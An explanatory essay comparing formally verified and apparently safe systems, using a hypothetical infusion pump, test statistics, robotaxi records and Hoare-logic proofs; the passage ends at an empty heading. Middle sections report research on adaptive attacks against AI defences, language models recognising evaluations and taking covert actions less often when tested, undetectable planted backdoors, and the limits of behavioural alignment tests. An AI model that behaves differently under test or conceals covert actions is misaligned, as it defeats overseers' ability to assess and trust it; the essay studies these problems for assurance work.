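# Verifiable safety and apparent safety in engineered systems: what formal verification can and cannot establish

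## Safety claims and the evidence behind them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers use it on microprocessors, railway signalling and aircraft software, and some researchers want to use it on AI systems. The older and much more common way to gain confidence in a machine is to test it, put it to work and see whether anything goes wrong. Either method can lead engineers to say "this system is safe", and readers cannot tell from that claim alone which method they used.

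A hypothetical drug infusion pump delivers a drug through a tube into a patient at a rate that a nurse programs, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of the drug is dangerous, so the hospital's most important requirement is that the pump's software must never let a patient receive more than 10 mL within any 60 minutes.

Two manufacturers, also invented, tell the hospital that their pumps meet this requirement. Manufacturer A has had 4,000 pumps on wards for six years and knows of no overdose. Manufacturer B has sold hardly any pumps but offers a proof that no sequence of button presses can make the software deliver more than 10 mL in any 60 minutes, provided that the pump's clock keeps time and each turn of the motor pushes out no more than a known volume.

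Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides the case for an infusion pump's safety into a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim (*Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, 2014). Manufacturers A and B make the same claim, but their evidence differs, and each needs a different argument to link it to the claim.

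The example is invented, but the safety of real infusion pumps is a concern. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009, and firms carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. Some of the events may have come from user error, but the FDA linked many to design and engineering faults. One pump had a software fault called key bounce, which occasionally made it register a single keystroke as several, so that a typed 0 became 00. With outside researchers, the FDA has developed reference specifications that manufacturers can adapt to verify their own pumps. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) works from a general model of an infusion pump towards the claim that the pump gives no dose immediately after an alarm, and *Verifying User Interfaces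 using SPARK Ada* (2025) considers the design of an actual syringe pump, the T34.

### Apparent and verifiable safety

Apparent safety is safety that people infer only from the absence of observed failures in tests or use, as with Manufacturer A's pump. Manufacturer B's pump has verifiable safety, which rests on an argument that others can check, with its assumptions stated.

Both definitions concern evidence. Suppose the two companies had written identical software and put it in identical pumps. The pumps would be equally safe, but the hospital would have different evidence for each. It could have an expert check Manufacturer B's proof, then have a technician measure the motor and the clock. For Manufacturer A's pump it has a clean record, and how strong that evidence is depends on how many hours the pumps ran and under what conditions.

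So an apparently safe system may well be safe, and a verified system can still hurt someone. The FDA's list of pump hazards includes a pump that hangs much higher than the point where the drug enters the body, so that gravity pulls the drug down the tube. The patient then receives the drug even though Manufacturer B's software has not commanded any delivery. This flow violates the proof's assumption that the drug moves only when the motor turns. The list also includes a nurse setting up the pump with the wrong drug concentration. Every assumption in the proof can then hold, and the pump can stay below 10 mL all night, while the patient gets twice the intended dose.

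### What a proof is a proof of

The hospital's requirement is in English, which can be ambiguous. A programmer might read "60 minutes" as an hour on the clock and reset a counter at the start of each hour. A patient could then receive 20 mL in ten minutes, 10 mL at 1:55 and 10 mL at 2:05, without the counter exceeding its limit. The word "any" rules out this reading, but only if the specification preserves its meaning. "Receive" is also a problem because the software can't measure what enters the patient's vein. The specification has to refer to something the software can count, such as turns of the motor.

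The hospital's requirement belongs to a class with a technical name. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and set it apart from a liveness property, a statement that something must happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce lies in the set. P is a safety property when this holds for every run σ:

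if σ ∉ P, then there is some i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

where σᵢ means the first i states of the run. In words: if a run breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Let the pump deliver 6 mL at 2:00 and 5 mL at 2:40. At 2:40 the total for the past hour reaches 11 mL, and however well the pump behaves from then on, that run lies outside P.

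"Safety" in this sense is narrower than the everyday word. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety property cannot require that something eventually happens. A pump that delivers nothing meets the 10 mL limit, but a patient in severe pain would not call it safe, and the FDA counts under-delivery and delay as hazards alongside over-delivery. A safety property can, however, set a deadline. "The dose arrives within five minutes of the request" fails at an identifiable moment, when the five minutes run out, so it is a safety property in a model that includes a running clock, and an idle pump violates it. The claim in the newsletter *Computer Things* that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties is therefore a little too broad. A proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and Manufacturer B's proof covers one.

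Engineers call the check of a product against its specification verification, and they keep it apart from validation. NASA, in its *Systems Engineering Handbook*, ties verification to the "shall" statements in a requirements document, each of which needs objective evidence that the product meets it. Validation asks whether the product does what its users expect in the place where they will use it. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) split the matter more finely, because people can verify and validate the requirements as well as the product. For the pump that gives four questions:

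- Is the 10 mL rule well formed, complete and free of the clock-hour ambiguity?
- Is 10 mL in 60 minutes the right limit for this drug and these patients?
- Does the pump obey the rule?
- When real nurses run the pump on a real ward, do patients get what they need?

A formal proof answers the third question for a model of the pump. No proof can answer the second question, whether the specification expresses what people need, because that need is not a mathematical object. Yet a proof depends on this kind of validation more than any other. Alpern and Schneider acknowledged a similar limit in their own work. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, because "bad things" are not a well-defined concept.

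### When nobody has said what would be unsafe

Verification checks a system against a specification, so a system without one can't be verified. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (Manheim, 2023) makes this argument about machine learning. An engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then test whether it passes or fails for a given use. Manheim wrote that language models had no similar specification of what they must not do or where people must not use them. Testers checked for known failures, but there was no standard a model could fail. He concluded that it makes no sense to call such a model safe, or even partly safe.

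Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, a safety property P excludes every run in which a specified bad event occurs. If nobody specifies a bad event, P excludes no runs and is the set of all possible runs. Every program then satisfies P, including one that empties the pump's whole reservoir into the patient at once. That program could correctly be called "verified", but the hospital would learn nothing from this about whether the pump is safe.

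Readers of the post raised objections that had some merit. One said that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard for it exists. Another said that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though nobody has written a standard for bears. A third argued that testers can recognise some kinds of danger without a written definition, so if they try hard to make a model do harm and fail, that failure is evidence of safety. Manheim accepted that being safe is different from being known to be safe. He offered a narrower version of his title, that if nobody can say in what specific ways a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. He replied to the third objection that people who can recognise danger already have some idea of what unsafe means, and that if this idea is vague, so is the idea of safety it supports.

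The narrower version seems right, and it is enough here. The post's stronger claim, that any exploration of a model's safety is meaningless without a standard, fails on the third objection, because a tester can learn something from a vague idea of harm. Formal verification, however, requires an exact statement of the bad event, because otherwise there is nothing to prove.

### What "safety" covers in AI

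In AI an exact statement is harder to come by, partly because the word has spread. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the definition that dominates in safety engineering: a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, and what counts as acceptable is a value judgement that varies between industries. (This already differs from a safety property, which forbids an event outright and has no notion of an acceptable rate.)

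Fearnley and Habli describe two ways in which the meaning of "safety" has widened in discussions of AI. The word now covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic discrimination, damage to democratic institutions and the loss of human control to future systems. It also covers milder harms, such as low mood or emotional dependence on a chatbot, whereas safety engineers traditionally looked at injury, death and severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli's evidence is a selection of statements from governments, institutes and researchers, which shows that the wider uses exist but not how common they are. Calling existential risk a new kind of harm is also debatable, since human extinction is harm to human health on any reading, though the concern with humanity's control over its own future is newer.

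They take no position on whether widening the concept of safety is progress. The argument for it is that it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean and draws attention to harms that a purely technical assessment would miss. As a counterargument, they quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun".

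Some harms do not fit the definition of a safety property as they stand, because they cannot be traced to a single moment in one run of a system. A pump overdose can be, but the erosion of trust in elections cannot. A biased hiring program may make decisions that each look defensible alone, so the bias shows only when many applicants are compared. To apply verification to such harms, someone has to choose a narrower event to stand in for them and justify the substitution.

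Safety claims can apply to a component or to a whole system. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argues that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is a component of one (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The FDA's guidance similarly includes the tubing, the network, the room, the user and the patient in the "infusion pump system". A proof about the software alone covers one part of that system and relies on assumptions about the rest.

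### From the need to the device

Manufacturer B's claim therefore depends on a chain of six links: the human need, the specification, a model of the pump and its surroundings, the proof, the proof checker (the program that accepts or rejects a formal proof), and the pump at the bedside. The part of the model that describes the surroundings (hardware, users, attackers, the physical world) is called the environment model.

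| Link | In the pump | What a break means |
|---|---|---|
| Human need | Patients must not get a dangerous amount of the drug | The hospital has misjudged what is dangerous, for example because 10 mL is already too much for a child. |
| Specification | No more than 10 mL in any 60 minutes, in exact terms | The formal statement permits something that the hospital meant to forbid. |
| Model of system and environment | The program, the motor, the clock, the button presses | The real pump or its surroundings can do something that the model leaves out, such as let drug flow by gravity. |
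| Proof | The reasoning from the model to the 10 mL limit | A step does not follow, so the model may exceed the limit after all. |
| Proof checker | The program that checks each step | The checker accepts a faulty proof as a correct one. |
| Deployed system | The pump on the ward | The pump runs something other than what the manufacturer verified, such as a later version of the software. |

If the proof has a gap, the pump may still never exceed 10 mL in its working life. But the hospital would have lost its reason to expect that, and until somebody repaired the proof, it could only rely on the track record, as Manufacturer A's customers do.

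## What tests and accident-free records can show

If certain assumptions hold, simple arithmetic turns a clean record like Manufacturer A's into a limit on how often the pumps fail.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a pump overdoses patients at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that each hour carries the same small risk whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it runs for n hours without an overdose is

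e^(−λn)

If λ were 3/n, the probability of n failure-free hours would be e^(−3), just under 5%, and any higher rate would make it lower. So after n failure-free hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the exact numerator is −ln 0.05, or 2.996). The 95% is a property of the method, because a system whose true rate is above 3/n would run for n hours without failure less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular pump's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand.

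If each of Manufacturer A's 4,000 pumps has run for twelve hours a day over the six years, the fleet has logged about 105 million hours, and the rule gives an upper limit of one overdose per 35 million hours. The fleet runs for about 17.5 million hours a year, so its clean record is compatible with an overdose every two years.

The rule requires very long tests when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, by their account, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. To support it by testing alone, n has to be 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion hours. One unit would need about 342,000 years.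 Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate an even longer time, 1.14 million years. Their figure is longer because it is the average wait for a first failure, and because their target, a one in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission, is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

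They also examine two ways around the problem. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from how fast the program improves. For one program with published data, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run all three, and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Better versions might fail independently, but showing this for a highly reliable system would take as much testing as the original problem.

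Littlewood and Strigini express the same limit in terms of belief. An observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and then watches a system run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will last another t hours. Someone with strong prior evidence can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence. In their example, an observer who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must have roughly believed that before the test began.

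Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this had shifted the doubt to whether the simulated test conditions are right and whether the program that checks each output does so correctly. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for.

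*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and testing. Careful development therefore probably achieves much more than tests can demonstrate in advance. But this record took years of passenger flights to build, so it was not available when the first aircraft entered service.

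### What driverless cars have logged

People die on American roads often enough for the arithmetic to come within reach. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, start from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They ask how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. With R as the probability of getting through one mile safely and C as the confidence level, they use

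C = 1 − Rⁿ

which for rare failures is the 3/n rule again, counted in miles. The answer is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That is the minimum, for cars that never kill anyone. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety against fatal crashes by test-driving before release, though a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes in general.

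Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, within 2% of RAND's 275 million. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths over those miles, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

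The evidence is much better for more common events. Waymo (2026) claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Clubic reports that the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Luck can't plausibly explain that gap, but an error in the estimate for human drivers could explain some of it. Waymo makes that estimate itself, including a 32% adjustment for injury crashes that drivers never report.

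TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. On about 50 million earlier miles, the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

A short accident-free record shows very little about safety. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) reports that self-driving passenger vehicles there covered 189,300 km in nine months without an accident that injured or killed anyone. By the 3/n rule, their true rate could still be as high as about 16 such accidents per million km, 43 times the rate of 0.37 for human drivers in Singapore. To support a claim that they are no worse than human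 drivers, the vehicles would need about 8.1 million accident-free km, which would take some 20 years at the latest quarter's pace. Of 2,330 passengers who answered a survey, 98% said they felt safe. Vehicles in the scheme also had safety operators on board, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026), so human intervention may account for part of the record.

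### What the rule takes for granted

The 3/n rule is valid only if the tests resemble later use, the system stays the same, nobody is searching for inputs that make it fail, and somebody notices every failure. If ward staff attribute a death from an overdose to the patient's illness, the failure won't appear in Manufacturer A's record.

Waymo's experience in autumn 2026 shows how the first two conditions can fail. Millions of miles on city streets are little evidence of how a driverless car will handle closed freeway lanes. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

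AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the company also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over two software faults, one involving closed lanes and the other involving police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had begun sending out a fix for the second fault in mid-September. The cars that received it no longer run the software on which the record up to June is based.

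On a strict reading, every such fix sets n back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be. In practice, engineers keep most of their earlier confidence after a small change, which is often sensible. But they do so because they understand the change, and the miles driven before it are no evidence that they understand it correctly.

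A hospital that moves Manufacturer A's pumps from adult wards to a children's ward has the same problem, even though the software is unchanged. Nurses there will program different rates, in an order that may never have come up before.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

Suppose that one in a trillion sequences of key presses makes a pump empty its reservoir. A hospital would have to try about 3 trillion random sequences to support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that. Nurses would almost certainly never enter the fatal sequence by accident, so the pump is safe in ordinary use. But an attacker who has read the code can enter it on the first attempt, so the failure rate under normal use doesn't measure the risk from an attack.

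Image classifiers, the programs that label what a picture shows, have a severe form of this weakness. An attacker can make the program label a cat as a truck by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the classifier's answer. By 2018 researchers had published many defences and tested them against the known attacks.

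*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked largely by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no smooth slope. These defences scored well because standard attacks failed to find harmful inputs that still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences relied on training the classifier on attacked images.

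The original tests need not have been careless for this to happen. They measured how the defences fared against attacks that other people had designed earlier, for other targets, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same with language models, where attackers who adapted to each defence defeated most of the published defences they tried. Adding more attacks to the test helps only if they include the one somebody will invent next year. (A robustness certificate avoids the problem for small changes to a given input, because it covers all of them, whether or not anybody has thought of them.)

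### When a system behaves differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the emissions controls fully on during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

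No number of laboratory tests would have exposed this discrepancy. With a million tests, the formula would have given a tight bound, but only on how often the cars exceed the limit in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the signs of a test were missing.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised tests, but a language model can learn to respond to the signs of a test without anybody intending it, because its training material contains many descriptions of AI tests and because test scenarios often look artificial. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured this in a joint study published in September 2025. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of safety tests in which the model's written reasoning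 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

This matters only if the model then acts differently, and the study has some evidence that it does. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as withholding information that the user ought to have, the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models took covert actions less often when they identified the situation as a test in their reasoning than when they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore be an effect of the tests, and 0.4% may be too low an estimate for ordinary use, though it is hard to say by how much. The 20.6% figure is also limited, because it includes only the cases in which the model put the observation into words.

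Testers can do what the West Virginia researchers did and make the test resemble ordinary use, for instance by replaying real conversations to test a language model. It's fairly clear when a car test achieves this, because driving on a road is ordinary use, but testers of a language model don't know in advance which details of a prompt will influence its behaviour.

### When behaviour does not reveal the difference

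Road measurements revealed how much Volkswagen's cars polluted. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that no practical amount of testing can find certain dangerous differences between two systems. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, say to decide on loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets anybody with a secret key get the decision they want by slightly altering any application.

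One of their theorems covers testers who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the classifier. Any classifier can be given a backdoor such that no efficient tester without the backdoor's key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's size, which includes every practical test. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and online banking requires.

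A stronger but narrower theorem covers certain simple ways of training a network. When a network is trained in one of these ways, even a tester who has the complete network and its training data cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, which cryptographers also use to protect data against future quantum computers, is hard to solve.

The 3/n rule is consistent with both theorems. If a tester runs n loan applications through the backdoored classifier and finds no errors, the rule gives a correct bound on the error rate for ordinary applicants. That bound does not apply to an applicant who holds the key. Both theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor deliberately, so they don't suggest that existing systems contain such backdoors or that one could arise by accident. The stronger theorem does not cover the large networks behind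 current chatbots. A customer who supervises the training, or does it in-house, has other grounds for confidence.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks more generally whether behavioural tests can establish that a language model is aligned, meaning roughly that it is disposed to act as its developers intend. He assumes that testers run a finite number of tests and observe only behaviour, and that the model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is being tested. Under these assumptions, an aligned model and a model that merely complies when tested can produce exactly the same results, so passing the tests leaves both possibilities open. Stricter tests rule out some models that would pass easier ones, but they never leave the aligned model as the only possibility.

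The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so a critic should examine those. The argument would no longer apply if testers could remove every clue, or could read a model's dispositions from its internal workings. A buyer also may not need to know a model's underlying disposition. A buyer who wants to know how often the model gives customers harmful answers can sample its real conversations with them and use the 3/n bound, as long as the model and the customers don't change much.

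### What tests do well

Testing is a practical way to show that a system meets a modest reliability target. To show that a pump's alarm fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, a hospital needs 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, which 100 pumps can provide in under two weeks. Testing can also refute a claim that a failure never happens, since one failure is enough.

Tests also exercise the real system, including the parts that nobody thought to describe. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and Manufacturer B's description leaves out gravity flow. A technician who hangs the pump too high with the motor off may see this flow without knowing how siphons work or suspecting that anything is wrong. A tester can also notice key bounce, whether or not any model of the pump includes keypads.

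Such cases arise on public roads without anyone planning them. AutoSpies describes a crash in May 2026 in which a police officer waved for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. An engineer could now write that situation into a specification and verify later versions of the software against it.

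## How a program is proved to meet a specification

To verify software against a specification, an engineer needs both in a form precise enough to calculate with. In Manufacturer B's pump the most important piece of software is the dose check, and a simplified version fits on one line. The program measures amounts in tenths of a millilitre, so the 10 mL limit is 100. A counter called "given" returns to 0 at the start of each clock hour. When a request for an amount r ≥ 0 arrives, the program runs

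if given + r ≤ 100 then (given := given + r; deliver r)

and otherwise does nothing. The sign := gives the variable on its left a new value. (This check limits each clock hour, which is weaker than the hospital's limit for any 60 minutes.)

### The proof, one request at a time

Alan Turing suggested in 1949 that programmers attach assertions to a program, so that somebody could check each one separately. Robert Floyd made this a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, as Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, recount. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, extended it to ordinary program text. His notation, the Hoare triple, now usually looks like this:

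{P} S {Q}

It means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

Let d be the amount that the pump has delivered so far in the current clock hour. The program doesn't store d, which exists only in the proof, where "deliver r" becomes d := d + r. Let I stand for the condition

0 ≤ given ≤ 100 and given = d

The triple to prove is then

{I and r ≥ 0} dose check {I}

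Hoare's rule for assignments says that if a condition must be true of x after x := t, it must be true of t beforehand. So the engineer starts with the condition she wants at the end and works backwards through the assignments, replacing the variable on the left of each one, wherever it appears in the condition, with the expression on the right.

| Point in the program | What has to be true there |
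|---|---|
| After both assignments | 0 ≤ given ≤ 100 and given = d |
| Before d := d + r | 0 ≤ given ≤ 100 and given = d + r |
| Before given := given + r | 0 ≤ given + r ≤ 100 and given + r = d + r |

The program reaches the first assignment only if the check has passed, so at that point I is true, r ≥ 0 and given + r ≤ 100. The sum given + r is at least 0 because both numbers are, and at most 100 because of the check. It equals d + r because given equals d. If the check fails, the program changes nothing and I stays true. At the start of each hour, given and d both become 0, which also makes I true.

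I is therefore an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. If it is true after one request, it is true after two, and so on for any number of requests. The proof covers sequences of any length because it reasons about one request from any state in which I is true. Testing would have to run each sequence separately. If requests are limited to whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are about 10²⁰ different sequences of ten requests, and a tester who ran a million sequences a second would need 3.5 million years to run them all.

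The proof needs given = d, even though the goal is only d ≤ 100, because d ≤ 100 is not an invariant by itself. If given is 0 and d is 100, a request for 50 passes the check and raises d to 150. The real pump never reaches a state where given is 0 and d is 100, but the proof has to exclude it, and given = d does so. Finding a condition strong enough to exclude such states is often the hardest part of a proof.

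Hoare's triples also cover only program runs that finish, a limitation logicians call partial correctness. If the dose check froze before delivering anything, the triple would still be true. Total correctness adds a proof that the program finishes.

### When 90 plus 200 makes 34

The proof so far treats given and r as mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Suppose the pump's chip stores the counter in eight bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and its arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 255. If the counter is at 90 and somebody requests 200, or 20 mL, the true sum is 290, but the chip computes 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below 100, the check passes and the pump delivers the 20 mL, which brings the hour's total to 29 mL. The counter is now at 34, so the pump will allow another 6.6 mL.

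Every step of the proof is correct for a machine whose whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, but the pump's chip isn't such a machine. On the chip, the step `given + r = d + r` fails because the left side wraps round to 34, while `d`, the amount of drug actually delivered, rises to 290.

Hoare addressed this problem in his original paper, describing three things a computer might do when a result is too large: stop the program, substitute the largest number it can store, or wrap round. Any proof that depends on which of these happens has to state it, and then applies only to machines that behave that way. The dose check is safe under the first two, because a chip that stops delivers nothing and a chip that substitutes 255 refuses the request.

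A verifier that models the chip's arithmetic requires a proof, for every addition, that the result fits. Here it has to establish given + r ≤ 255, which does not follow from I and r ≥ 0, so verification fails. Manufacturer B can repair the program by changing the check to

r ≤ 100 − given

The two checks are equivalent for mathematical whole numbers. On the chip, only the new one is safe, because condition `I` keeps `given` at or below 100, so the subtraction always gives a result from 0 to 100.

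### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can prove every true one. According to Apt and Olderog, Hoare's rules are sound in that every triple they yield is true (as partial correctness), provided the facts about numbers used in the proof are true. Truth here depends on an interpretation, which fixes what "number" and "+" mean. So even though the rules are sound, the first proof can be valid and still not apply to an eight-bit chip.

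Hoare's rules are incomplete by themselves. They can't even prove that x differs from 1 after x := 0, because that requires the arithmetical fact that 0 differs from 1. Adding a proof system for arithmetic doesn't make them complete, since no such system proves every true statement of arithmetic. Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that every true triple about a simple program with loops would have a proof if an engineer could look up any true statement about numbers and her notation could describe every set of states that a program can reach.

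A computer may fail to find a proof even when one exists. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic method that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program, so each method below needs human help or lacks at least one of those three properties.

### Deductive proof with automatic solvers

Deductive verification automates the argument about the dose check. The programmer writes the program, its specification, and its invariants. A tool such as Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates these into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. For each formula, the solver proves it, returns a counterexample, or gives no definite answer.

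An SMT solver proves a claim by searching for an exception and showing that none exists. For the pump, an exception would be a set of whole numbers that satisfy I, r ≥ 0 and given + r ≤ 100, but for which given + r is below 0, above 100 or different from d + r. One part of the solver handles the "and" and "or" and picks one of these three alternatives, say that given + r is below 0. Another part handles the arithmetic and rules out this alternative because it contradicts given ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0. Once all three are ruled out, the solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, which means that no exception exists.

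Real queries are much longer. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. Checking only that each pass through its loop preserves the invariant takes a query of about 6,000 lines, because Verus adds many background facts about lists and other standard constructs.

The method often fails because the programmer can't find the right invariant or the solver runs out of time. A timeout can depend on details that have no bearing on the claim. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 variants of queries that differed only in the order of their statements. They counted a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished some variants and timed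 out on others. Up to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Z3 was unstable on 29% of difficult queries from model checking. Irrelevant facts in a query are one known cause of instability, according to *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025).

Instability can make a proof stop working after somebody renames a variable, but it can't make a false claim pass. A bug in the solver is more dangerous, because the solver could answer "unsat" when an exception exists. Researchers have found bugs in existing solvers, and Z3 has more than 519,000 lines of code. Shah and colleagues wrote a solver with about 13,600 lines that produces a separately checkable proof for every "unsat". It is only slightly slower on the queries it was built for. On Verus queries set aside during development, it solved 86.7% within ten seconds,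 compared with 90.5% for cvc5.

### Model checking

A model checker takes a property to check and a description of the system as a set of states with steps between them. It explores every state the system can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it. The user does not have to supply an invariant.

The corrected pump is a very small system by these standards. Its counter has 101 possible values and a request has 256, so a computer must check 25,856 cases, which takes a fraction of a second. If the pump used the original check and eight-bit arithmetic, the model checker would return a failing run such as "request 90, then request 200", which an engineer could replay on a real pump.

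The method fails when there are too many states. To enforce the hospital's actual rule, a pump has to store how much it gave in each of the last 60 minutes. There are more than 10⁴⁴ ways to fill those 60 entries without exceeding 100 in total, so no computer could check them one at a time. Researchers call this growth "state explosion." The usual remedy is to work with formulas that each describe many states. For example, the formula x < y covers infinitely many pairs of numbers (Rushby 2010, *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*). Rushby described systems with 10³⁰⁰ states as routine for solvers that use such formulas, so the difficulty depends less on the number of states than on how compactly formulas can describe them.

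Another remedy is to search only runs of up to k steps, which is bounded model checking. The checker gives a solver this formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬(P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Init describes the starting state, T a single step and P the property, which for the pump is d ≤ 100. A solution is a run in which the property fails within k steps. With the original check on the eight-bit chip, a search with k = 1 finds nothing, because one request can't overflow a counter that starts at 0. That result is correct for single requests but gives no evidence about a second request, and a search with k = 2 finds the overdose.

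Bounded search can sometimes be extended to a proof for runs of any length by a technique called k-induction. Besides checking the first k steps, the engineer proves that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. This can succeed where one-step induction fails, but it can't prove d ≤ 100 for the pump without a stronger property. From the impossible state where given is 0 and d is 100, the pump can reject any number of oversized requests, leaving both numbers unchanged, and then accept one for 50, violating d ≤ 100. The engineer still has to add given = d to the property being proved.

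### Abstract interpretation

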